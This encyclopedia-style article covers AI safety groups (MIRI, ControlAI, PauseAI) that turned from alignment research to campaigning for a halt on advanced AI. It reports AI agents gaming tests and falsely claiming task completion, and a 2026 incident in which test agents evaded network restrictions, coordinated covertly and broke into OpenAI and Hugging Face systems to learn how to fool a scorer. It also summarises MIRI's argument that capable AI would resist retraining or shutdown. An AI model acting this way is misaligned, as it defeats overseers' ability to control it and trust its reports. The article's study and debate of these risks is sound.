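# AI safety organizations that turned from alignment research to campaigning for a halt

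## Misalignment, the remedies proposed for it, and the groups that want a halt

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. Several groups regard misalignment as the main danger from advanced AI and doubt that researchers will learn to prevent it in time, so they press governments to stop companies from building more capable systems. These groups include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and two campaign organizations, ControlAI and PauseAI.

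### What misalignment looks like

Suppose a company trains a model to write software that works. Nobody there has time to read every program the model writes, so the company runs automatic tests and rewards the model whenever a program passes. The model earns the reward by writing a good program, but also by writing a bad one that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers. The model can drift into faking its results without anyone being malicious, because the company rewards passing the tests, which is not quite what the company wants.

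Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, doubts that fixes like catching and penalizing faked results will keep working. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. He argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores, and that penalized models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. He thinks none of the available fixes is reliable yet.

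A coding assistant that fakes a test is a nuisance, but the same fault could be dangerous in a system with far more ability and freedom to act. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* (2026) reports that during internal testing at OpenAI in July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) got around network restrictions, communicated through unauthorized channels and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Christiano thinks the episode followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim at full control. MIRI's research scientists had already given a bleaker forecast in *The Problem* (2024), where they expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade.

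### Fixing the model or stopping the company

Remedies for misalignment can come from inside an AI company or from outside it. An in-house fix is one the company designs and applies itself, such as better training, more testing before release, or closer monitoring of models in use. The penalty for faked test results is an in-house fix, and so is a company's written promise to add safeguards as its models grow more capable. All of these let the company continue building AI models.

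An external stop is a limit that a law or treaty imposes on AI development. A legislature might ban training models above a certain size, or governments might agree not to let anyone build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. An external stop appeals to people who think nobody knows how to align a model, because it does not depend on that knowledge. However, governments would have to agree on a limit and enforce it against companies and countries that would gain by cheating.

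Many policies fall between these extremes. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, leading developers agreed in an accord at the White House to let outside evaluators work within their labs, as Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) recounts. The evaluators are outsiders, but the companies volunteered for the checks and development continues.

Some critics of AI safety research claim that describing the danger as misalignment favors fixes made inside AI companies. If the problem is a system with the wrong goals, they argue, then the engineers who build such systems should fix it, and the companies keep control of the remedy. MIRI, ControlAI and PauseAI seem to contradict this, because they fear misalignment and want governments to shut down the companies' most advanced work. It is less clear whether they refute the critics, because a few exceptions need not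 disprove a claim about where a way of thinking usually leads.

### The public statements of 2023

The argument reached a wide public only after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. About a week after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Labs and independent experts would spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would then audit.

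The best-known early call for a stop was a letter that also called for technical work, and the stop was meant to allow time for that work. The letter covered more than misalignment. Its signatories worried about propaganda, machines taking people's jobs, and unelected technology leaders making decisions for everyone, as well as about losing control of civilization.

Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and more than 1,000 others signed the letter, and the count has since passed 31,000. Fortune (2023) noted that the letter asked for a verifiable pause without explaining how anyone would verify it. The pause never happened, and six months later Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) found that work on advanced AI was continuing at speed. Axios also suggested that the organizers might be succeeding in the longer run, since voters were telling pollsters about their fears, the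 White House had pushed technology executives into safety commitments, and regulators from Europe to China were hurrying to finish their rules. It is hard to tell how much of that the letter caused, because millions of people were using ChatGPT at the same time.

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization, published a much shorter text, the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) counted over 300 signatories that day. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed,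 but no leader from Meta did.

The sentence contains no remedy, so an executive who believed his own company's safety team was the answer could sign it alongside someone who wanted a world treaty. That is probably part of why the list of signatories was so broad, and the center presented the statement as a way to open up discussion. Campaigners for an external stop have relied on it ever since. ControlAI's home page opens with the comparison to nuclear war, and MIRI quotes the sentence near the top of *The Problem*.

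### MIRI, ControlAI and PauseAI

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, when it was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute began working on what was later called alignment. MIRI describes itself as the first organization to work on aligning superintelligence as a technical problem. In 2023, after growing more pessimistic about that work for several years, it put policy and public communication ahead of research. It now wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved the alignment problem. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made this case to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which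 Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) call an instant bestseller.

ControlAI began in October 2023, shortly before the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It first campaigned against "responsible scaling policies", which the large AI companies were promoting as their own rules for what precautions to take as they trained more powerful models. ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* argues that these policies would in practice let companies scale up without limits. By its own account, the group kept an endorsement of them out of the summit's communiqué. Andrea Miotti founded and runs ControlAI, which its *About Us* describes as a nonprofit company in Britain and a 501(c)(4) organization in the United States. That tax status leaves more room for lobbying than MIRI's 501(c)(3). ControlAI asks governments to prohibit superintelligence,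 which its *Superintelligent AI* defines as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act at once instead of waiting for another warning shot.

PauseAI is a volunteer movement that Joep Meindertsma started in Utrecht, in the Netherlands, in May 2023. He had put his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the risk that AI might end humanity. The movement's first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. PauseAI's *About Us* lists national chapters in countries including Sweden and Nigeria, and a separate American organization, PauseAI US, which runs its own campaigns. The movement wants to pause the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, until developers can prove it safe and keep it under democratic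 control.

MIRI was a research institute that spent about two decades on alignment and on building up the field before it turned to campaigning, so its history can show what makes alignment researchers lose faith in a technical remedy. The founders of ControlAI and PauseAI, by contrast, set out to campaign from the start, and neither group had a research program to abandon. These two groups show that people can go straight from fearing uncontrollable AI to demanding an external stop.

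The groups also differ in how much they rely on the misalignment argument. MIRI's case rests almost wholly on it. ControlAI talks mostly about control, arguing that nobody should build AI vastly more powerful than humans because nobody knows how to control it. PauseAI adds other concerns. In its 2024 proposal (PauseAI, 2024), it calls for a ban on training AI with copyrighted material, partly to slow the growth of inequality, and argues that even a safe superintelligence would be too powerful for one company or country to control.

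### Pause, halt, ban and pacing

In 2026 a milder demand from inside the AI companies gained ground. In late July employees asked the US government to help slow the industry down, as Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026) reported. According to Townhall, an open letter by frontier-lab employees urging the industry to "pace the frontier" drew over 1,300 signatures. Amodei then published an essay calling for slower gains in capability. None of them asked for a halt, and the difference matters to campaigners. When the US senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill against superintelligence that September, he said that people racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes, and that easing off the gas pedal would not be enough (Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026)).

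Four words cover most of the demands, and people often use them loosely.

| Term | Effect on development | What ends it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stops it for a time | A date, or a step within fairly easy reach | The six months in the Future of Life Institute letter |
| Halt | Stops it indefinitely | Stated conditions, which may take decades to meet | MIRI: until someone solves alignment |
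| Ban | Forbids one class of system and leaves the rest alone | Repeal, unless the ban carries conditions | ControlAI: no superintelligence |
| Pacing | Slows it without stopping it | Nothing in particular | The 2026 letter from frontier-lab employees |

The names groups give their demands do not always match what they ask for, and PauseAI's "pause" is really a halt. In October 2024 it asked for a stop to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely, and added that if alignment proves unsolvable, nobody should ever train such systems. By February 2025 its headline demand was a "temporary pause" on the most powerful general systems, with no mention of GPT-4 (PauseAI (2025)). The condition for lifting it stayed the same, so the pause would be temporary only if people learn how to build these systems safely.

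In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI calls for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until human understanding has changed drastically and people can keep such systems out of malicious or careless hands. It does not want the halt to be permanent, and says it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. If governments do not agree to a moratorium, MIRI's fallback is an "off switch": the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, should policymakers later decide they must.

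A ban can also end when certain conditions are met, as a halt does. The Future of Life Institute followed its 2023 letter with a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. The proposal is formally a ban because it concerns one class of system. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement.

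The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, a bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, combines a pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Companies would have to suspend work on advanced AI until a new federal department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. Officials could therefore end the pause by hiring people and writing regulations, without a scientific breakthrough. Congress has not passed the bill, and Sanders intends to revive it when the new Congress meets in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* (2026). TechRadar contrasts his plan with the pacing that OpenAI has described, in which the company would raise limits on its models' intelligence step by step as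 its own safety techniques improve.

These demands also leave open who has to stop, and whether they should do it alone. PauseAI wants individual countries, above all the United States, to act now. It also asks for a treaty, because it doesn't expect any country to hold back for long while others race ahead. In November 2026 the question of stopping alone split people who agree about the danger. The blogger Scott Alexander, who supports a global pause, objected to campaigners telling companies, their employees and whole countries to stop regardless of what anyone else does. According to *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, a critique by thezvi, Alexander reasons that a global pause probably won't happen, and that humanity's survival may then depend on companies that take alignment seriously. Those companies, he argues, are also the most likely to heed a call to stop. So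 he wants campaigners to push for a global pause while those companies keep working on alignment in case the pause doesn't happen. In reply, thezvi argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to carry on.

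## Why doubt about alignment leads to a demand to stop development

A researcher who expects alignment to fail could work harder on it, look for a cruder way to keep AI systems in check, or change careers. She needs some further beliefs before she demands a worldwide halt. No group sets out the argument in quite this form, but the writings of MIRI and ControlAI contain all of these premises:

1. Companies may soon build AI systems capable of causing a catastrophe.
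2. Alignment research is moving too slowly to make those systems safe in time.
3. No company can remove the danger by stopping alone, because its competitors would carry on.
4. Governments could stop all of them.
5. Effort spent on winning a halt now does more good than the same effort spent on alignment research.

Anyone who accepts premises 1 to 4 has a reason to want a halt, but they could still spend their career on alignment research if they thought governments would almost certainly never agree to one. Only premise 5 gives them a reason to change what they do.

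### Pessimism alone does not favor campaigning

A small model, which is the writer's own illustration and uses invented numbers, makes the difference clearer. Let p0 be the chance of a good outcome without a halt, p1 the chance with a halt, and h the chance that a halt happens. The total chance of a good outcome is then (1 − h) × p0 + h × p1.

A pessimist might set p0 at 0.05, p1 at 0.5 and h at 0.02. If campaigners add one percentage point to h, the total rises by 0.01 × (0.5 − 0.05), or 0.0045. If researchers add one point to p0, the total rises by 0.01 × 0.98, or 0.0098, because their work helps only in the 98% of cases where no halt comes. Campaigning therefore raises the total more only if the same effort raises h more than about 2.2 times as much as it would raise p0.

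| Outlook (h = 0.02 throughout) | p0 | p1 | How many times as far campaigning must move h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Pessimist without any hope for alignment in time | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Optimist | 0.5 | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Pessimist who thinks a halt would barely help | 0.05 | 0.1 | 19.6 |

For someone already pessimistic about alignment, losing her remaining hope does little to change whether she favors campaigning for a halt. Her view of what a halt would achieve matters much more. But pessimism does strengthen the case for campaigning in another way. Someone who thinks the field lacks even the basic ideas will expect a year of research to barely change p0, so even a slight increase in h is enough to make campaigning the better choice. MIRI took roughly this view in its 2024 strategy update, which called policy work "very unlikely to save us" and every other known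 plan even less likely to do so.

The model treats a halt as all or nothing, which is a little unfair to campaigners, who might win milder rules that give researchers some extra time. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is writing only for himself, argues that even limited or temporary success in restraining AI could make a significant difference.

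### How soon, and how dangerous

In *The Problem*, MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the fall of 2023, their median estimate for human-level general AI was nine years, and one outlier estimated 52. People can disagree this much and still accept the premise that advanced AI is coming soon, because "soon" only has to mean before alignment is solved. For example, if alignment takes thirty years, AI that arrives in fifteen is too early.

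According to MIRI, an AI is useful for long, complicated tasks because it keeps steering towards a result when something gets in the way. The chess program Stockfish already works like this. It never eases up on an opponent, and when a move spoils its plan, it finds another. MIRI argues that this persistence would make a far more capable system dangerous if it had the wrong goal, because people who tried to retrain it or switch it off would be obstacles too. Money, computers and influence would help it reach almost any goal, so it would tend to gather them at people's expense.

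MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at upward of 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Geoffrey Hinton, whom MIRI quotes in support, has said that 10% within twenty years would be a reasonable number to give governments, but that he thinks the risk is more than 50%. A 10% chance of extinction is a good reason to want a halt but a weaker reason to give up research, because the chance of survival without a halt (p0) is then about 0.9 and a halt can add at most 0.1. In the model, campaigning would have to raise the chance of a halt (h) at least 9.8 times as much as research raises p0 to improve the odds of survival equally.

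### Whether alignment research is too slow

MIRI (2024) concluded that alignment research, including its own, "has gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". *The Problem* explains why. Engineers build a modern AI system by running a training process that adjusts a huge network until its behavior scores well, rather than by writing it line by line, and they can't read the result. Training can therefore reward good behavior without anyone knowing what goal produced it.

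MIRI compares training an AI with evolution, which selected humans for having descendants and produced creatures that like sugar and fat. Those tastes served that end until people invented junk food. Engineers normally handle such surprises by letting a system fail and then fixing it. MIRI expects many of the worst problems to appear only in systems already too capable to fail safely, so the first serious attempt would have to succeed.

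Andrea Miotti of ControlAI makes a simpler version of the argument in the online magazine Persuasion. He writes that growth in AI capabilities is drastically outpacing research into understanding and controlling AI, and cites Dario Amodei's remark that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models.

One commenter on MIRI's 2024 update argued that science often looks stuck until a sudden breakthrough. Late nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the medium they thought light must travel through, before Einstein showed that they didn't need it. The commenter estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence about how hard the problem is. The commenter wanted more people to work on it from different starting points, and worried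 that the push into policy would draw them away.

This is a good argument for funding unusual researchers. It doesn't make building superintelligence any safer in the meantime, since nobody can plan when a breakthrough will come. But it weakens the case for moving effort out of research, because one new idea could raise p0 a lot. Someone answering comments on MIRI's behalf was comfortable assuming that nobody will solve alignment in time, and said they would be much less keen on government intervention without that assumption.

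Another commenter, who had been arguing with MIRI since 2011, thought it had once been overconfident about solving alignment quickly and was now probably overconfident about how hard it is, because nobody can be so certain this far ahead. The commenter put the chance of doom from failed alignment at about 50%, and the chance of doom even if alignment succeeds also at about 50%, since people might misuse the power it gave them. The commenter thought these risks were more than enough to justify something like a pause, so the objection weakens the case for campaigning instead of research but not the demand for a halt. Those two figures make p0 about 0.25, and if p1 stays at 0.5, campaigning must move h 3.9 times as far.

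#### AI agents that do alignment research

The claim that research is too slow assumes that people do it, but Anthropic has been testing whether AI can instead. Earlier in 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They wrote that the field had far more promising ideas than people to try them.

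In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) extended the approach to ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and jailbreaks, in which a user words a harmful request so that the model complies. For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model and compared scores. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one chip, and a run could last up to 48 hours. The agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five tests of the fault without seeing the questions. The researchers kept a further test secret and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

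In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents tackled ten faults one at a time and found a method that helped with each, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. The best methods also improved results on the secret tests and kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight human safety researchers, with up to eight hours each, proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human proposals closed 20% on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150.

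The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

Chen and colleagues also tried having a weaker model align a stronger one, as companies may one day want to do. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which had already received some alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version closed 65% of the gap on the same ten faults. The released Opus 4.8 reached 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training.

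This is limited evidence against the pessimists, because all ten faults are ones that researchers already know how to measure. The version on Anthropic's blog had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the paper's title dropped "reliably" and added "well-characterized". Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive further heavy training on other tasks. They also warn, much as the campaigners do, that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because some faults appear only when an agent works for days, and each experiment on those takes a long time.

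MIRI fears faults that nobody has seen yet. It doesn't claim that the known faults in today's models are beyond repair. An agent can't improve its score on a test for unseen faults, because no such test exists. So the August results should raise p0 for someone who expects future faults to resemble present ones, but should barely raise it for someone who shares MIRI's fear.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that letting AI do alignment research could produce convincing but false reassurance even if no agent is trying to sabotage anything. In the plan they examine, each generation of agents helps judge whether the next is safe. Many of these judgments have no clear right answer, such as how much an honesty test on a weak model reveals about a powerful one.

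AI agents learn from human approval, so the mistakes that remain in their work tend to be the ones human reviewers miss. Agents built from the same model may repeat the same mistake, in which case a hundred studies that seem to confirm one another provide little more evidence than one. In most sciences a later experiment would expose the error, but with alignment people might discover it only after releasing the system.

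Bowkis and colleagues are among those who doubt the current plan for alignment but don't conclude that everyone must stop. They note that on impossible coding tasks Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. Their remedy is more research on training agents to make hard judgments reliably.

#### The Hugging Face breach

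The July 2026 breach seems to be much stronger evidence for the pessimists. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them worked together on the attack. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on one board in less than a week. Some risked failing their own task so that the group could learn something.

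The agents were taking a hacking test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their board. The agents rarely gave up. Most had already found the answers by a shortcut, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had got them. Cotra found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted to learn more about the scorer and how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check, so the attack gained them nothing.

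OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during an earlier training run that fed into the main model involved, and that the training had rewarded it. This is the same fault as in a coding model that learns to fool its tests, but on a far larger scale. Cotra thinks the incident is more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover, and she expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. Some of her readers were less sure. One asked what the takeover would consist of, another suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their task, and a third wondered why OpenAI hadn't disconnected the test machines from the internet.

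OpenAI had left many of its product safeguards out of this test. When it later reran the test with the ordinary ChatGPT setup and instructions, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says that the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, had it been running in July. These are the company's own measurements of its safeguards, but if they are right, in-house fixes could have prevented most of the harm.

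In July, however, OpenAI ran no such monitoring on this test and had not yet added the automatic alerts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several early signs. The breach is probably better evidence about how carefully a leading company works than about whether anyone can solve alignment. Campaigners can still use it, since a fix helps little if the company applies it only after the damage.

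### Stopping alone

After the breach, OpenAI paused some training of the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold when it published its account on August 26. Campaigners doubt that voluntary pauses like this do much good. In Persuasion, Miotti argues that even if one brilliant scientist solved alignment, nobody could stop another company or country from rushing ahead without the solution.

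Carlsmith describes two ways a company can stop on its own. If it is ahead, it can use its lead to do safety work, but only until its competitors catch up. Or it can drop out and let others pass it, in which case the others still pose the danger. Dropping out has some value, since the company could put more of its money into safety research that everyone can use.

He also asks whether rivals could stop together. In his example, two countries are racing to build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country gets there first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the other country is rushing, you have good reason to rush too. But if it holds back, rushing would raise the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, and it's hard to think of a gain that would justify that.

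In Carlsmith's example of an AI race, each side does better by copying the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma instead, in which each side does better by betraying the other whatever the other does. A promise to hold back is much easier to keep in a stag hunt, provided each side believes the other will keep it. The example fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger, because that government will rush regardless and won't want an agreement. Campaigners therefore have to convince leaders that the risk is real before they can hope for a treaty.

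### What could go wrong with a halt

Governments can stop a product. Miotti recounts how the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, which forced the company to disable both. Stopping research in every country is much harder, but Miotti thinks it is possible because advanced AI depends on scarce chips and on data centers too large to hide.

Miotti warns that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could, within a few years, let people build superintelligence with so few resources that nobody could monitor them. He uses this as a reason to hurry, but it is also a problem for his proposal, because a halt would become easier to evade every year unless it also restrained progress in chips and algorithms. Meanwhile the most scrupulous countries would fall behind, and Carlsmith worries that this would cede ground to authoritarian governments.

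A halt that everyone obeys could still go wrong by creating what researchers call an overhang. Suppose governments stop large training runs for five years while factories go on making chips. When the halt ends, companies can use all the accumulated computing power at once, and capabilities advance suddenly instead of gradually. People would then have less time to notice problems and adapt. A short pause might even leave them worse off than no pause. In that case p1 would be below p0, and the model would imply that campaigners should not want to succeed.

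One reply is that a sudden jump is less frightening if researchers solve alignment during the five years. This is one reason to end a halt when a condition is met instead of on a set date, as MIRI proposes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, describes a worldwide moratorium that might last decades.

However, a halt without an end date might never end. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that there is a considerable chance society would drift into a permanent ban, as it may have done with some other technologies. MIRI concedes that regulators may struggle to tell when it is safe to proceed. A body with the power to stop AI everywhere would also be dangerous, and Carlsmith's main concern about international restraint is that it tends to concentrate power.

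Because of these risks, Carlsmith finds it easier to defend building the ability to stop AI development than stopping it immediately. MIRI's "off switch" is based on the same idea, and its governance team thinks many people should support building one even if they doubt that misaligned AI is dangerous.

### Making people more capable first

If human researchers are not clever enough to align a superintelligence, giving them more time won't help much. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI come close to this view. According to a footnote in MIRI's 2024 update, both believe that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They want people to become more intelligent first, and the smarter people to then work on alignment. Others at MIRI have more hope for ordinary researchers.

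MIRI's claim that the first serious attempt has to succeed helps explain this view. People usually solve hard problems by learning from their mistakes, and Soares and Yudkowsky don't expect that chance here. MIRI also argues that regulators would find it hard to tell whether a superintelligent AI is safe, whereas enhancing people carries far lower risks and has much clearer signs of success. One way to enhance people is uploading, which means copying a human brain into a computer in enough detail that the copy thinks like the person.

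Readers of the update disagreed about whether any of this could happen in time. One thought that enhancing intelligence by selecting embryos would take decades or generations, and that gene editing couldn't raise it above the normal range. Another replied that scientists already knew enough gene variants to raise an embryo's IQ by about 30 points. Even if that is true, the child would need some 25 years to become a researcher. Several people disliked uploading because whoever owned the computer would have total power over the uploaded person.

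Anyone who holds this view needs a very long halt. A six-month or even five-year pause would end with the same people facing the same problem, so p1 would be barely higher than p0. A halt of several decades could make p1 much higher, but governments seem less likely to agree to one, so h would be lower.

### Where the same effort does more

MIRI shifted its effort partly because it had come to think a halt was more likely than it once believed, after policymakers and the public took talk of extinction more seriously in 2023 than it had expected. In 2025, its governance team still found too little consensus or political will for a halt. MIRI argues that the work can be useful later, because a frightening but survivable disaster might change minds quickly, and governments would then need a ready plan.

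Carlsmith supports significant effort on restraint but rejects the idea that people in AI safety should more or less give up on technical work. He thinks research is worthwhile even for those who expect alignment to be difficult, above all research on making automated alignment researchers safe. Restraint and research also help each other. AI agents may one day do most of the alignment work, and they too will need the time that restraint can provide.

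Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented in a footnote to the 2024 update. She agreed that MIRI could contribute to a policy push in the short term, but thought its greater comparative advantage lay in research, and wanted it to do more technical work that would support regulation, such as safety standards. Comparative advantage also matters for individuals choosing between research and campaigning. A gifted mathematician with little aptitude for policy work might move p0 a little and h not at all, while a former legislative aide might do the reverse, even if they agree on every number in the model.

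## How MIRI moved from alignment research to campaigning

MIRI changed its strategy several times before turning to campaigning. It started in 2000, aiming to build smarter-than-human AI quickly. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its official purpose until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Eliezer Yudkowsky's word for what researchers now call aligned. MIRI dates its move to the alignment problem to around 2003, but a draft of *Creating Friendly AI* came out in April 2001, so the change was probably gradual.

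From about 2006 to 2012, the institute spent most of its effort trying to build communities that cared about threats to humanity's survival and about clear thinking. One of them was the rationality community, a network of readers that grew up around Yudkowsky's online essays. Technical research became MIRI's main work again in 2013.

### Agent Foundations

In 2013, MIRI took up a line of research it called Agent Foundations. Nate Soares, a former Google and Microsoft engineer who is now MIRI's president, was one of the people behind it. The Brazilian magazine Exame, in *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026), says he was among the first to use the term "AI alignment", in 2014.

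MIRI's researchers wanted to know what it would mean for a machine to reason and choose well. Standard theories of rational choice describe an ideal agent that is separate from the world and instantly knows everything that follows from what it knows. A real AI would be a program inside the world with limited time to think, and it might rewrite itself or build a successor. The researchers doubted that anyone could reliably align such a system without first understanding these situations, so they worked mostly on mathematics and much less on the AI models of the day.

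One of their problems was how to reason about mathematical statements whose truth is uncertain. Someone may suspect that a very large number is prime without having checked. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this doubt, because it assumes an ideal reasoner who knows everything that follows from the rules of arithmetic. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues at MIRI proposed a solution, logical induction. It uses an imaginary market in tickets that pay $1 if a mathematical statement turns out to be true. The price of each ticket is the reasoner's probability for that statement. The reasoner has to set prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If the prices ignored a pattern that was easy to spot, some trader could keep making money from it, so the reasoner has to learn such patterns, often long before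 anyone finds a proof. The method is far too slow to use in a real AI system, but it showed that sensible doubt about mathematics is possible in principle.

Another problem was how to choose when somebody can predict the choice. A newsletter from those years mentions work on using logical induction in decision theory, and a MIRI paper titled "Cheating Death in Damascus". In the story behind the title, Death tells a man in Damascus that he will come for him tomorrow. The man could flee to Aleppo, but Death predicts people almost perfectly and will be waiting in whichever city the man picks. If the man considers only what his journey would cause, he can never settle. Once he expects to flee, Death is probably in Aleppo and staying looks better, but once he expects to stay, fleeing looks better. The paper, by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein, suggests that he treat his decision as the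 result of a procedure that Death has also worked through. He will then see that Death will be wherever he goes, so he may as well stay and save the cost of the trip. The situation is less fanciful for software, since another program could read its code and predict what it will do.

Work like this is several steps away from making any actual AI system safe, so its value depended on how much time was left. Soares and Yudkowsky later lost confidence in it for that reason.

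### The program that "largely failed"

In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to a new set of alignment projects that needed much more engineering. Soares announced in 2018 that MIRI would keep most of the results private by default. In December 2020 he wrote that this push "has, at this point, largely failed", as MIRI later quoted him, meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Their judgment is weaker evidence about alignment than a published negative result would be, because outsiders had seen little of the work and could hardly tell whether the ideas were bad or MIRI had failed to make them work.

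MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and spent the next two years looking for a better plan. The Agent Foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI did not try to expand it. Staff debated with other researchers, wrote up their views, and helped set up a shared office for other groups, including Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit.

In late 2021 Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and said he saw no way out through hard work alone. On April 1, 2022, he announced a new strategy for MIRI, "death with dignity", saying that humanity was clearly not going to solve alignment. The post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, as Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. MIRI had lost faith in its own research program by the end of 2020, but it didn't begin asking governments for a halt until more than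 two years later.

### A shift in 2023

MIRI changed its strategy in 2023, according to the January 2024 announcement by Malo Bourgon, who had recently become chief executive. At the end of 2024, MIRI again said it had begun to pivot in 2023. In March 2023, TIME had published Yudkowsky's article demanding an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs. People often date the turn too late, to 2024, because MIRI announced its new strategy then. Exame also dates it too late, treating the 2025 book as the moment when Soares gave up on the technical route.

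MIRI was slow to change how it described itself. In his *Written statement* to a US Senate forum, dated November 29, Bourgon (2023) told lawmakers that "we study the technical challenges involved in making smarter-than-human AI systems safe". By then MIRI had been campaigning for months, and its next strategy announcement put policy and communications first. The shift therefore took most of a year, starting with Yudkowsky's public demands and ending with the formal description of MIRI's new priorities.

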